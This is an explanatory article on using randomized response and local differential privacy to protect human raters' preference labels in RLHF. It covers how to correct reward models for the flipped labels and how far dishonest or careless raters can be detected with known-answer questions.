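# Can Dishonest Raters Hide Behind Randomized Response in Preference Annotation?

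## How randomized response protects a rater's preference

Randomized response is a technique for asking people sensitive questions without learning any one person's answer. Each respondent uses a chance device, such as a coin or a die, to decide whether to report truthfully or falsely. Nobody who sees a single report can tell which it is, but anyone who knows the odds of the device can work out from enough reports roughly how many people hold each view. S. L. Warner proposed the technique for survey interviews in 1965, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to the judgments that people called raters make about language model output. The noise that hides an honest rater's opinion also hides a rater who lies, clicks at random or ignores the device, to an extent that depends on the device's odds.

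### What a preference label gives away

A developer has a language model write two responses to the same prompt, asks a rater which is better, and records the choice as a preference label. The developer then fits a reward model to many labels, which gives every response a numerical score, and trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to relate scores to labels. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A is e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)). This is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when A leads by two points. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones while keeping the model near its starting point.

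Some preference labels can reveal private information about the rater, though most seem harmless, such as a choice of the clearer of two summaries. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that choices on politically charged prompts can expose a person's stance or group membership, which could lead to harassment or discrimination at work, and that health, finance and legal assistance carry similar risks. *PROPS* (2025) notes that labels can also reveal personality traits. For *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng, He and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o write 1,697 financial scenarios, each with a high-risk and a low-risk response. A rater who labelled those pairs would in effect be answering a questionnaire about their own appetite for risk. Similarly, a choice between an answer that recommends surgery and one that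 recommends waiting might reflect the rater's own diagnosis.

In all of these cases the rater's choice is secret, but the text can be public. OpenAI's TL;DR dataset, which Jiang and colleagues use as an illustration, pairs public Reddit posts with model-written summaries, so only the rater's choice is private. Randomized response suits this situation because it protects the choice but not the prompt or the responses. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that these can be sensitive too. Someone who asks a chatbot about his symptoms and then rates the two replies has probably revealed more in the question than in the rating.

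### From Warner's cards to the flipped label

Warner's idea was to randomize the question. Suppose an interviewer hands out shuffled cards, three quarters of which read "I have evaded tax" and one quarter "I have never evaded tax". The respondent draws a card, keeps it hidden, and says only whether the statement on it is true. A "yes" could come from a tax evader with the first card or an honest taxpayer with the second. If 30% of respondents say yes, the share of evaders is 10%, because 10% of people would say yes to the first card and 90% to the second, and 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30. The method fails only when the two cards are equally common, because the share of yes answers is then 50% however many people have evaded tax.

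*Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a version with coins. A fair coin is tossed for each true answer. If it lands tails, the truth is reported; if it lands heads, a second toss determines the report. The report is true three times in four, as with the cards.

For preference labels the answer is "A is better" or "B is better", and the device simply keeps or flips it. The literature fixes the odds with a privacy parameter ε:

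- keep the label with probability p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)
- flip it with probability 1 − p = 1 / (e^ε + 1)

The odds of keeping a preference rather than flipping it are then e^ε to 1. The cards and the coins both give odds of 3 to 1, so their ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

The reason for writing the odds this way is a definition. A randomizer satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two true answers and any set of possible reports, the probability of a report in that set under one answer is at most e^ε times its probability under the other. "Local" means that the noise goes in before the report reaches the collector. Two lines show that the flipped label meets the definition:

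P(report A | prefers A) / P(report A | prefers B) = p / (1 − p) = e^ε

P(report B | prefers A) / P(report B | prefers B) = (1 − p) / p = e^−ε

Neither ratio exceeds e^ε, and swapping the two preferences only swaps the ratios. (The set containing both reports has probability 1 either way.)

Jiang and colleagues explain that a rater's report can multiply or divide an observer's prior odds about the rater's view by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so a guess of 50% can rise to at most 73%. The bound holds even if the observer has unlimited computing power and knows the prompt and both responses. However, it covers only a single label, and a rater who submits hundreds needs the stronger kind of guarantee that Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) pursue in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*.

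For a yes-or-no answer, these odds give the most precise estimate that the privacy guarantee allows. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026), which uses the same mechanism for a different purpose, explains that these odds keep the two groups of respondents further apart than those of any other two-answer device with the same ε.

### Getting the group's answer back

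Let s be the true share of raters who prefer A, and q the share of reports that favor A. Reports for A come from people who prefer A and keep their label, and from people who prefer B and have it flipped. On average, therefore,

q = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − s) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·s

and solving for s gives

s = (q − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

The denominator is the interesting part. Putting in the value of p, 2p − 1 = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). Its inverse is the noise correction factor,

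c(ε) = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1),

and the estimate becomes s = 1/2 + c(ε)·(q − 1/2). The flips pull the reported share toward one half, and the collector stretches it back out by c(ε). Since the average of q is exactly the expression above, the estimate is unbiased: it has no tendency to come out too high or too low. With labels coded as +1 and −1 the rule is shorter still, because multiplying each noisy label by c(ε) gives a number whose average is the true label.

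The stretching magnifies chance error along with the signal. When opinion is fairly evenly split, the standard error grows by a factor of about c(ε), so n noisy labels are roughly as informative as n/c(ε)² labels without noise.

| Privacy parameter ε | Labels flipped | c(ε) | Noiseless labels that 1,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 4.08 | about 60 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.16 | about 214 |
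| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | about 580 |
| 4 | 2% | 1.04 | about 929 |

The last row (ε = 4) offers almost no protection, because a report can shift an observer's odds by a factor of 55.

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare the same two answers to a question about retirement savings, one cautious and one risky, and 700 prefer the cautious answer. In a typical run with ε = 1, 512 of the 700 keep their label and 188 have it flipped; of the other 300, 219 keep theirs and 81 have it flipped. The collector receives 512 + 81 = 593 reports for the cautious answer and estimates that 0.5 + 2.16 × (0.593 − 0.5), or about 70%, of raters prefer it. If the raters are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 without flipping. At ε = 0.5, it would be 6.4 points.

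Only 219 of the 407 raters recorded as preferring the risky answer actually prefer it. An employer who obtained the file and singled out one of the 407 as a gambler would be right 54% of the time. In total, the file contains 269 wrong labels even though every rater was honest, and the collector can't tell which ones they are.

### From a share to a reward model

A reward model needs more than one share because it has to fit thousands of different comparisons, most of which only one or a few raters have seen. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) made an early and influential attempt at this problem in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*. They assumed that a response's score is a weighted sum of d known features and asked how accurately a collector can recover the weights from n flipped labels. They proved that privacy adds an error of the order of √(d/n) / (e^ε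 − 1), and that no method that uses only locally private labels can avoid an added error of that order. Their experiments were simulations with synthetic features and 1,000 to 10,000 synthetic labels.

The collector can fit the reward model by ordinary maximum likelihood, with the flips included in the prediction. If the reward model puts the chance of preferring A at P, the chance of a report for A is (2p − 1)·P + (1 − p), and the collector picks the scores that make the observed reports most likely. Weng and colleagues proved that this method achieves a near-optimal rate at any ε. An earlier proof by Chowdhury and colleagues covered only ε above a threshold, where privacy is weak, so they designed a special loss function to remove the bias, and later papers adopted it. Weng and colleagues also compared maximum likelihood with two of the special losses on 1,442 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF,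 a public safety dataset, with flips at ε = 0.5. Under all three methods, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 61% to 62% of cases. The results varied by two to three points between random seeds, so the experiment could not have detected a small difference, but it gives no reason to prefer the special losses.

At ε = 1, if 90% of raters prefer one response, only 68% of the reports favor it. A model trained on these reports without correction learns a much weaker preference than the raters hold. Jiang and colleagues ran this uncorrected version of DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. The trained model ranked the preferred response higher on 64.8% of test pairs with the original labels, 60.3% with flips at ε = 1, and 58.6% with flips at ε = 0.5. The average margin between preferred and rejected responses fell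 far more, from 0.39 to 0.11 and then 0.04. This bias is a reason to correct for the flips before giving up on label flipping, though Jiang and colleagues abandon flipping because of it and put the noise into training instead.

However, correction cannot restore lost information. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, derive the same discount for reward models as for a simple share, with n randomized labels counting as n/c(ε)² clean ones. They trained a reward model on 38,821 HH-RLHF comparisons with randomized labels and used it to improve a small Llama model. The win rate was 53.0% at ε = 0.1, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2, against 53.8% for the model before any preference training. Their formula helps explain the result at ε = 0.1, where the device flips 47.5% of labels and all 38,821 carry about as much information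 as 97 clean ones. DPO on the original labels reached 70.4%, but it is a different training method, so the flips may not account for the whole gap.

### Who holds the coin

The formulas assume that somebody flips the labels at the stated odds. The flipping can happen in three places, and each requires trust from different people.

The rater can randomize the answer by hand. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) describes a survey version in which the respondent draws a sealed envelope containing either the sensitive question or an innocuous one, and the interviewer records the answer without knowing which question was asked. A rater who throws a die at home is in the same position. This method requires the least trust from the rater, who can see that the die is fair and that nobody is looking, and the most from the collector, who cannot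 check that the rater threw the die or followed the result.

Software on the rater's own device can do the randomizing instead. The rater clicks on the preferred response, and the program randomly flips the choice or leaves it alone, then sends only the result over the network. Google's Chrome browser has used a system of this kind, called RAPPOR, to detect security problems. Ordinary raters can no longer ignore a die roll, though they can still click on the response they don't prefer. They also have to trust that the program does what the developer promises.

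The third place where the label can be flipped is the collector's own server. The rater sends the true label, and the collector flips it before storing, sharing or training on it. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* presents its coin version this way, with the data holder tossing the coins over records it already has. The arithmetic is the same, but the protection is weaker because the collector sees the true label, which local differential privacy forbids. The flipping still protects the rater from others, such as a thief who steals the flipped file or a user who probes the finished model, but only as long as nobody goes back to the raw labels. A collector who sees the true labels anyway also has less reason to flip each one, because it can add noise once, during the fitting, instead. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that the error from this noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while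 the error from flipping every label shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

### Use in practice

As of December 2026, no AI lab appears to have announced that it collects preference labels through randomized response, and no public preference dataset appears to have come from raters who used it. A company could be using it internally without disclosing it.

The closest system in use is Apple's method, described in 2025, for learning what people request from Genmoji, its tool for generating custom emoji. Apple asks the devices of users who have opted in whether they have seen a particular fragment of a prompt. Each device sends either the true answer or a random one, and Apple sets the noise so that a term becomes visible only when hundreds of people use it. A related system for email is closer to a comparison. Apple sends devices numerical representations of several synthetic messages, and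 each device picks the one most like its owner's recent mail. Apple learns which messages are popular across all devices, but not which one any single device picked. However, software makes these choices, so nobody gives an opinion about which message is better.

The experiments on preference data all follow the third plan, with researchers acting as the collector. Wu and colleagues flipped labels in HH-RLHF years after Anthropic's raters had entered them. Jiang and colleagues did the same in HH-RLHF and two other public datasets, TL;DR and UltraFeedback, and Weng and colleagues did so in PKU-SafeRLHF and their own synthetic finance set. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses sensitive answers on religion, politics and gender from the World Values Survey, but it too adds the noise afterwards, to a single combined answer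 per question. Its results also show that a large ε can give little protection. Randomized response performed about as well as unprotected training as ε approached 10, but at ε = 9, with four possible answers, it alters on average less than one of the 1,500 training labels.

In all of these studies, a computer program flipped the labels at exactly the stated odds, and the people who had provided them didn't know about the flipping. The results show how much the noise degrades a model, but give no evidence on whether raters would follow a randomizer if given one, or would answer differently if they knew it protected them.

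## Lying, careless clicking and ignoring the randomizer

A dishonest rater can give the randomizer a false preference or misreport its output. The randomizer still adds noise to a false preference, but a false report bypasses that noise.

### Three kinds of dishonest rater

Let x be the preference a rater really holds, x′ the preference the rater enters, and y the report. An honest rater enters x′ = x and lets the randomizer turn it into y. Dishonest raters depart from this in different ways:

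- A lying rater enters the opposite of x and lets the randomizer work as intended.
- A careless rater also lets the randomizer work, but enters an x′ that has nothing to do with x, having never judged the responses.
- A noncompliant rater chooses y directly, so the randomizer has no influence on it.

*Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions* (Clark and Desharnais, 1998) distinguishes lying, which is answering contrary to fact, from cheating, which is not answering as the randomizer directs. In its surveys, a respondent tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and says "yes" on tails regardless. The definition of lying needs a small adjustment for preference labels, because a rater who prefers A and whose die lands on "flip" will report B, which is contrary to fact but is what the collector asked for. Whether a rater has lied therefore depends on whether the preference they entered into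 the randomizer was their true one.

Computer scientists make nearly the same distinction. In *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) use the term "input manipulation" for participants who follow the procedure honestly but with made-up data, which can happen in any data collection, private or not. They contrast it with an attack in which participants send whatever messages they like.

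The table shows what each rater contributes when ε = 1 and every rater truly prefers A. The values in the last column are the reports, coded as +1 for A and −1 for B, multiplied by the noise correction factor, 2.16.

| Rater | Preference entered | Chance of a report for A | Average label after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 73% | +1 |
| Lying | B | 27% | −1 |
| Careless | A or B at random | 50% | 0 |
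| Noncompliant, reports B | none | 0% | −2.16 |
| Noncompliant, reports A | none | 100% | +2.16 |

The randomizer flips lies as often as honest answers, so after the collector corrects for the flipping, a lie counts as much as an honest answer. A rater who ignores the randomizer submits an unflipped report, but the collector scales it up anyway, so it counts more than twice as much as an honest one. Careless labels favor neither answer on average, but they dilute everyone else's labels.

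Few raters are careless all the time. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models partial effort in two ways, each with a commitment level θ between 0 and 1. In the first, the rater judges a comparison properly with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. In the second, θ multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model. For example, a rater who chooses a response with a two-point lead 88% of the time at full effort (θ = 1) would choose it 73% of the time at θ = 0.5 and 50% at θ = 0.

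The first of these models is mathematically the same as randomized response. A rater who judges 46% of the comparisons and guesses the rest produces labels with the same odds as a fully attentive rater behind a randomizer at ε = 1. If that careless rater also uses the randomizer, only about 21% of the original signal is left, because carelessness and the randomizer each preserve 46% of the signal they receive.

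Theorists who study preference labels usually sort errors by when they happen rather than by motive. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) separate corruption before the privacy noise from corruption after it, and prove that the latter does more damage. Lies, careless answers and accidental clicks all belong to the first group. Weng and colleagues likewise use one model of corruption for both deliberate manipulation and recording errors. This is reasonable for a worst-case guarantee, but it treats random guesses, which largely cancel out, like lies that all push in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues also assume an adversary stronger than any ordinary rater, because it can inspect the whole dataset before choosing which labels to change.

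The three definitions fit labels better than they fit people. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes an anonymous contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies and would either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst output to sabotage the training. With a randomizer in place, the same contractor would be careless on some labels and lying on others.

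### What remains possible under each arrangement

Raters who throw a die at home can lie, click carelessly or ignore the die. Nobody records the preference they start from, so a liar here is someone who follows the die but starts from a preference they don't hold. At ε = 1 that person reports the false preference 73% of the time, while a rater who ignores the die to promote the same preference reports it every time. The collector can't tell from a single report which of the two sent it.

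Software on the rater's device removes noncompliance as long as no one tampers with it. A rater with some technical skill could alter the program, or write a script that sends labels straight to the collector's server. Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation, in which the device proves to the collector that it is running the unmodified program. Even with an unmodified program, a rater can get around the randomization if the interface displays the flipped label and allows another click, by repeating the choice until the desired label appears.

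When the collector flips the labels on its own server, raters have no access to the reports. Someone else, such as an employee, might edit the stored file, but that is tampering and unrelated to how raters behave. *SquareχPO* (2025) points out that if the collector keeps the true labels and adds noise only while fitting the model, corruption can occur only before the noise is added.

None of these arrangements prevents or detects lying or carelessness, because a randomizer can't check whether a preference is sincere or whether the rater read the responses.

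### Hard cases

A rater who finds the die tedious might skip it and just report the response they prefer. Every label from this rater is true, but the noncompliance still distorts the result because it exaggerates the size of the majority. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, 70% of whom preferred the cautious answer about retirement savings, the estimate at ε = 1 would rise to about 72% if a tenth of the raters skipped the die, and to 93% if all of them did.

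Other people throw the die but refuse to give the report it calls for. Clark and Desharnais give the example of a soldier who has never had sex with a man but is required by his coin toss to say that he has. He says "no" because he can't bear for anyone to suspect it. He has cheated without lying, so they warn against assuming that cheaters have done the thing they deny. In the retirement example, a rater who prefers the cautious answer might refuse to report the risky one when the die requires it. Another rater might prefer the risky answer and get a roll that allows reporting it, but report the cautious one out of embarrassment. Both raters break the rules and submit the same report, but only the first reports a true preference.

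Clark and Desharnais could define a cheater as someone who always says "no", because "yes" was the embarrassing answer to every question they considered. They assumed that people who always say "yes" were rare enough to ignore. Preference comparisons have no fixed safe answer, since A may be the embarrassing choice in one pair and B in the next. The definition of noncompliance therefore has to refer to the randomizer rather than a particular answer.

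A rater who pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its choice counts as careless, because the rater hasn't judged anything. But the copied labels are not random. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a judgment the rater reaches through effort from a "cheap signal" such as a chatbot's answer. Raters who copy from similar chatbots can agree with each other more often than raters who think for themselves, so their errors don't cancel out as those from random clicks do. The effect is much like collusion, though the raters may never have been in contact.

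A rater who reads the responses and then looks at a chatbot's opinion is harder to classify as honest or dishonest. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared labels on subjective tasks from people who worked alone with labels from people who saw a model's suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.47 when measured against the majority labels of people who worked alone, but 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. These labellers weren't dishonest, since they were doing what the researchers had asked, but a rater who secretly consults a chatbot "just to check" could end up entering much the same labels as one who copies it outright.

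An honest rater with unusual values belongs in none of the three categories. If 90% of people prefer a polite answer to a blunt one, a rater who prefers blunt answers sends reports with exactly the same probabilities as a liar who prefers polite ones. They differ only in x, which the collector never sees. On questions of taste or politics, no statistical test of the labels alone can separate the two. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about effort, that a thoughtful choice and a random one look the same if opinion on a comparison is evenly split.

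Raters who coordinate still fit the existing categories. Five people who agree to favor one company's products are lying if they click on responses they don't prefer, and noncompliant if they tamper with the program. Coordination pushes their errors in the same direction, and Cheu and colleagues model this by letting a single attacker direct every corrupted participant. One person with several accounts could also submit several supposedly independent opinions on the same comparison. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training platforms, including Outlier, which belongs to the data-labelling company Scale AI.

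### How common dishonest rating is

No known annotation project uses randomizers, so there are no figures on how often annotators ignore them, though survey respondents are known to do so. Deliberate lying is almost as hard to count. Most of the evidence is about carelessness and chatbot use.

Honest raters often disagree, so disagreement alone is not good evidence of dishonesty. If each honest rater independently has an 80% chance of preferring A, two of them will give the same label only 68% of the time. If a fifth of the raters click at random, agreement falls to 62%. With a randomizer at ε = 1, these figures become 54% and 52%. Low agreement could therefore come from a difficult question, careless raters or the randomizer itself.

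Disagreement is more informative when the answer is clear. Liu and colleagues compared a reward model's predictions with the human labels in six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, the model matched the human label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. It did substantially worse over all comparisons, so much of the disagreement seems to come from close calls. But even the clear cases could include a fair amount of guessing. A random click matches the model half the time, so a mismatch rate of 10% could mean that 20% of those labels were guesses. It could also mean that some raters made mistakes or held minority views, or that the reward model was wrong.

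Liu and colleagues also recruited 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, to label preference data that included some questions with known answers. Annotators who missed at least one of these questions were less accurate on the rest of the task than those who got them all right. This suggests that the quality of work varies from person to person, but low skill would produce the same pattern as low effort.

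*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models decide whether "they" refers to one person or several, reports a much higher rate of unusable work. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of their 41 crowd workers (56%), citing inattentiveness and poor quality. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The sample is small and the task was linguistic, so 56% is not an estimate for preference labelling, but it shows that more than half of a batch of paid annotators can produce unusable work.

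Evidence on chatbot use comes mainly from writing tasks. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in natural language processing. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed at least one answer that came from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience the share was 60%, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting such answers. As for the share of workers who use language models, the paper cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using one for open-ended questions, and a 2023 estimate of 30% to 40% for crowd workers producing text. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which had no rule against it.

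It is unclear how far these numbers apply to preference labels. Outsourcing a click saves less effort than outsourcing a paragraph, but a rater who is supposed to read two long responses first could still save several minutes. Copying is also harder to notice because a click has no writing style, and the researchers in the survey relied mostly on writing style and unusually fast completion.

By contrast, a study by Prolific found that AI chatbots were not yet infiltrating online surveys, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). But all the participants had high approval ratings from earlier work. Sean Westwood, a political scientist whose study had shown that chatbots could infiltrate such surveys, noted that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers use its detection tool.

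Reports on annotation firms are closer to the work that trains commercial models, but they give no rates. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes contractors after confirming that they used one. Futurism, drawing on internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, reports that a Scale AI program for Google was supposed to employ experts, but that contributors submitted gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024.

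Firms also make mistakes about who is cheating. Some OpenAI contractors review other contractors' work for AI use, and an internal document seen by Cox told them not to use automated detectors because these are unreliable. The reviewers relied on repetitive wording, punctuation and speed. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, summarizing a *Business Insider* investigation, describes publicly accessible Scale AI spreadsheets that marked named workers as "cheating". Other files listed contractors the company had banned by mistake.

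## When one dishonest rater can be detected

Randomized response seems to protect liars as well as it protects honest raters. If nobody can tell which preference a rater entered, nobody can tell that it was false. Put more exactly, the argument has three premises:

- The randomizer satisfies ε-local differential privacy, so any set of reports is at most e^ε times as likely after one entry as after another.
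- A dishonest rater differs from an honest one only in the preference entered.
- The collector judges raters by their reports alone.

When the right label for a comparison is A, an honest rater enters A and a liar enters B. Any test the collector could use amounts to a list of suspicious reports. If an honest rater's report is on the list with probability f, then by the definition of privacy a liar's report is on it with probability at most e^ε·f. At ε = 1, a test that flags 1% of honest raters catches at most 2.7% of liars.

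No choice of statistic can get around this. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) shows that a mechanism is ε-private exactly when every possible test obeys both this inequality and its mirror image, in which the chance of clearing an honest rater is at most e^ε times the chance of clearing a liar.

Randomized response reaches the limit. At ε = 1, honest raters report B 27% of the time and liars 73%. If the collector randomly flags one in 27 of the raters who report B, it flags 1% of honest raters and 2.7% of liars. This test would be of little use, because in a pool where a tenth of the raters lie, more than three quarters of the people it flagged would be honest.

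### Where the argument fails

The reasoning is valid for a single label, but raters usually submit many. With m independently randomized labels from the same rater, the ratios multiply and the limit becomes e^(mε)·f. *Distribution-Invariant Differential Privacy* (2021) derives the same expression for a series of private releases. At ε = 1 and f = 1%, the limit passes 100% at the fifth label and from then on rules out almost nothing.

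Five labels are still too few to catch most liars, because the simple product overstates how well a test can detect them. Kairouz and colleagues derived the exact limit for repeated releases, and flipped labels reach it. The table uses their formula at ε = 1 with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It assumes that the collector knows the right answers, that the honest rater always enters them and that the liar never does.

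| Labels from the rater | Simple limit on liars caught | Share the best test catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | over 100% | 38% |
| 10 | over 100% | 76% |
| 20 | over 100% | 98% |

A persistent liar can go undetected for a few labels but is almost certain to be exposed after 20, provided the collector has 20 right answers to compare them with. This comparison is impossible for questions of taste, which have no right answers.

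Honest raters lose privacy at the same rate. Suppose 20 of the comparisons concern gun control and one response in each pair favors stricter laws. At ε = 1, an observer could recognize 98% of the raters who consistently prefer those responses, while misjudging 1% of those who consistently prefer the others. A collector can detect a dishonest rater this way only because the privacy guarantee weakens as the rater submits more labels.

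The argument also assumes that the collector looks only at the reports. Rating software often records how long each comparison took, and randomizing the reports doesn't change those times. A rater who spends four seconds comparing two long responses hasn't read them. Timing can help detect careless raters, but it may miss a dishonest rater who takes as long as an honest one.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the randomizer's output, and a noncompliant rater sends something else. Suppose a rater always reports B. The test that flags one in 27 B reports catches this rater 3.7% of the time, already above the 2.7% limit, and the gap widens with every label. The freedom to send any message therefore makes an attacker easier to notice, even though Cheu and colleagues show that it also makes the attacker powerful.

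### Privacy for a label and privacy for a rater

The original argument would hold again if the privacy guarantee covered everything a rater submits. *Rate Optimality and Phase Transition for User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (Kent, Berrett and Yu, 2024) compares label-level and rater-level guarantees, which it calls "event-level" and "user-level". Label-level privacy requires the e^ε inequality to hold between two sets of answers that differ in one answer, while rater-level privacy requires it between any two sets, even if they differ in every answer. With a rater-level ε of 1, the 2.7% limit would apply to all of a rater's reports taken together, including the known answers.

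Most research on preference data offers only the weaker kind of privacy, which protects individual labels. Jiang and colleagues define privacy by comparing two datasets that differ in a single preference annotation, and Qi and colleagues also describe their protection as label-level. If a person contributed 500 labels under such a scheme, each label would be protected, but the opinions reflected in all of them would have hardly any protection.

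The simplest way to get rater-level privacy is to divide ε among the labels. For 1,000 labels and a total ε of 1, each label gets ε = 0.001. The randomizer then keeps a label 50.025% of the time, and the noise correction factor is about 2,000. By the n/c(ε)² rule, all 1,000 labels together carry 1/4,000 as much information as one noiseless label, so matching that label would take 4,000 raters and four million comparisons. A collector would learn about 850 times as much from each rater by asking for only one label at ε = 1.

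Kairouz and colleagues point out that adding up the ε values this way can't be improved on if the guarantee has to be strict. Allowing a small additive slack in the inequality, called δ, permits less noise. With δ set to one in 100,000, an older formula, which they quote and then improve, allows an ε of about 0.0063 per label and so lowers the correction factor to 316. The 1,000 labels are then worth about a hundredth of one noiseless label, which is 40 times better but still far too little to be useful.

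Zhang and colleagues examined this problem for reward models in 2025. With n raters, m labels per rater and d features, they found that dividing ε across flipped labels gives an error of the order of (d/ε)·√(m/n). The error grows with m, so a reward model gets worse as each rater does more work. Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, doesn't flip labels at all. At each training step, it takes these steps:

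1. Compute the average direction in which each sampled rater's labels would move the model.
2. Check that most of these averages lie close together, and stop if they don't.
3. Leave out raters whose average is far from the others.
4. Average the rest and add noise once.

Raters' averages vary less when each rater has many labels, so the noise can be smaller and the privacy error falls in proportion to 1/√m instead of rising.

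They tested AUP-RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts with 1,800 raters and 50 labels per rater, using GPT-4 as the judge. At a total ε of 3, every private method, including theirs, produced summaries that lost more often than they won against those from the model before preference training. At ε = 8, the win rate of AUP-RLHF with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 39% to 63%. For comparison, dividing an ε of 8 among 50 labels means flipping 46% of them, which reduces the 90,000 labels to the equivalent of about 570. But an ε of 8 gives a very weak guarantee, because e^8 is nearly 3,000 and a limit of 3,000 times f is rarely restrictive.

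AUP-RLHF also needs the original labels, so the collector can check every rater before adding noise. The step that leaves out unusual raters might remove some dishonest ones, along with honest people whose tastes are rare.

A rater's own device might provide rater-level privacy more efficiently if it first summarizes the rater's data and then randomizes the summary. Kent and colleagues studied this approach. For estimating an average, they found that n people with T observations each can give about the same accuracy as nT people with one observation each, as long as T isn't too large. More observations per person eventually stop helping, because the error can't vanish while the number of people stays fixed. The approach could work for estimating how often people prefer the shorter answer. But the results cover only averages and probability distributions, and a reward model learned from thousands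 of different comparisons is harder to estimate.

### Testing raters with known-answer questions

Under label-level privacy, then, the collector can test a rater by mixing in comparisons whose correct answers it already knows. The calculation above assumed that honest raters never make mistakes and that dishonest raters always lie. A more realistic problem is to distinguish an honest rater who makes mistakes from one who clicks at random.

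Let a be the honest rater's accuracy, meaning the chance of entering the right label on a known-answer question. The arithmetic is the same as for a group's share, so the expected agreement r between reports and right answers is

r = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − a) = 1/2 + (a − 1/2)/c(ε).

A careless rater has a = 1/2, so the second term is zero and agreement stays at 50% for any ε. The noise moves the honest rater's agreement toward the same 50%.

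Suppose the collector is willing to flag 5% of honest raters by mistake and wants to catch 90% of careless ones. In the usual normal approximation, the number of questions it needs is

n = [1.645·√(r(1 − r)) + 1.282 × 1/2]² / (r − 1/2)².

Here 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal-distribution values for 5% and 90%. The two terms in the numerator measure how much the scores of honest and careless raters vary by chance, and the denominator is the squared distance between them. For an honest accuracy of 80%:

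| Privacy parameter ε | Honest rater's agreement | Careless rater's agreement | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomizer | 80% | 50% | 19 |
| 2 | 73% | 50% | 37 |
| 1 | 64% | 50% | 107 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 50% | 392 |

At ε = 1, an honest rater should match about 68 of the 107 known answers and a careless one 53 or 54, and the collector would flag anyone who matches roughly 60 or fewer. For a rater with 1,000 comparisons to label, known-answer questions would make up 11% of the work at ε = 1 and 39% at ε = 0.5. If the collector randomly flips the labels on its own server, it can test the original labels and needs only 19 known-answer questions at any ε.

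Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens of known-answer questions and about a hundred. That is comfortably enough at ε = 2, slightly too few at ε = 1 and far too few at ε = 0.5. Their method for choosing the questions can reduce the number needed. A trained reward model scores every comparison, the collector takes those where the predicted preference is furthest from 50%, and human experts can then remove the doubtful ones. If honest raters get 90% of these questions right instead of 80%, the collector needs 58 at ε = 1 and 219 at ε = 0.5.

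The extreme case is a question that tells the rater which response to select. Anyone who reads it should answer correctly, but because randomized response flips some answers, the collector still needs 36 such questions at ε = 1. Raters can also easily spot these questions. In their Prolific experiment, Liu and colleagues compared instructions of this kind with known-answer questions that looked like ordinary comparisons. Whether a person passed the ordinary-looking questions better predicted their accuracy on the rest of the task.

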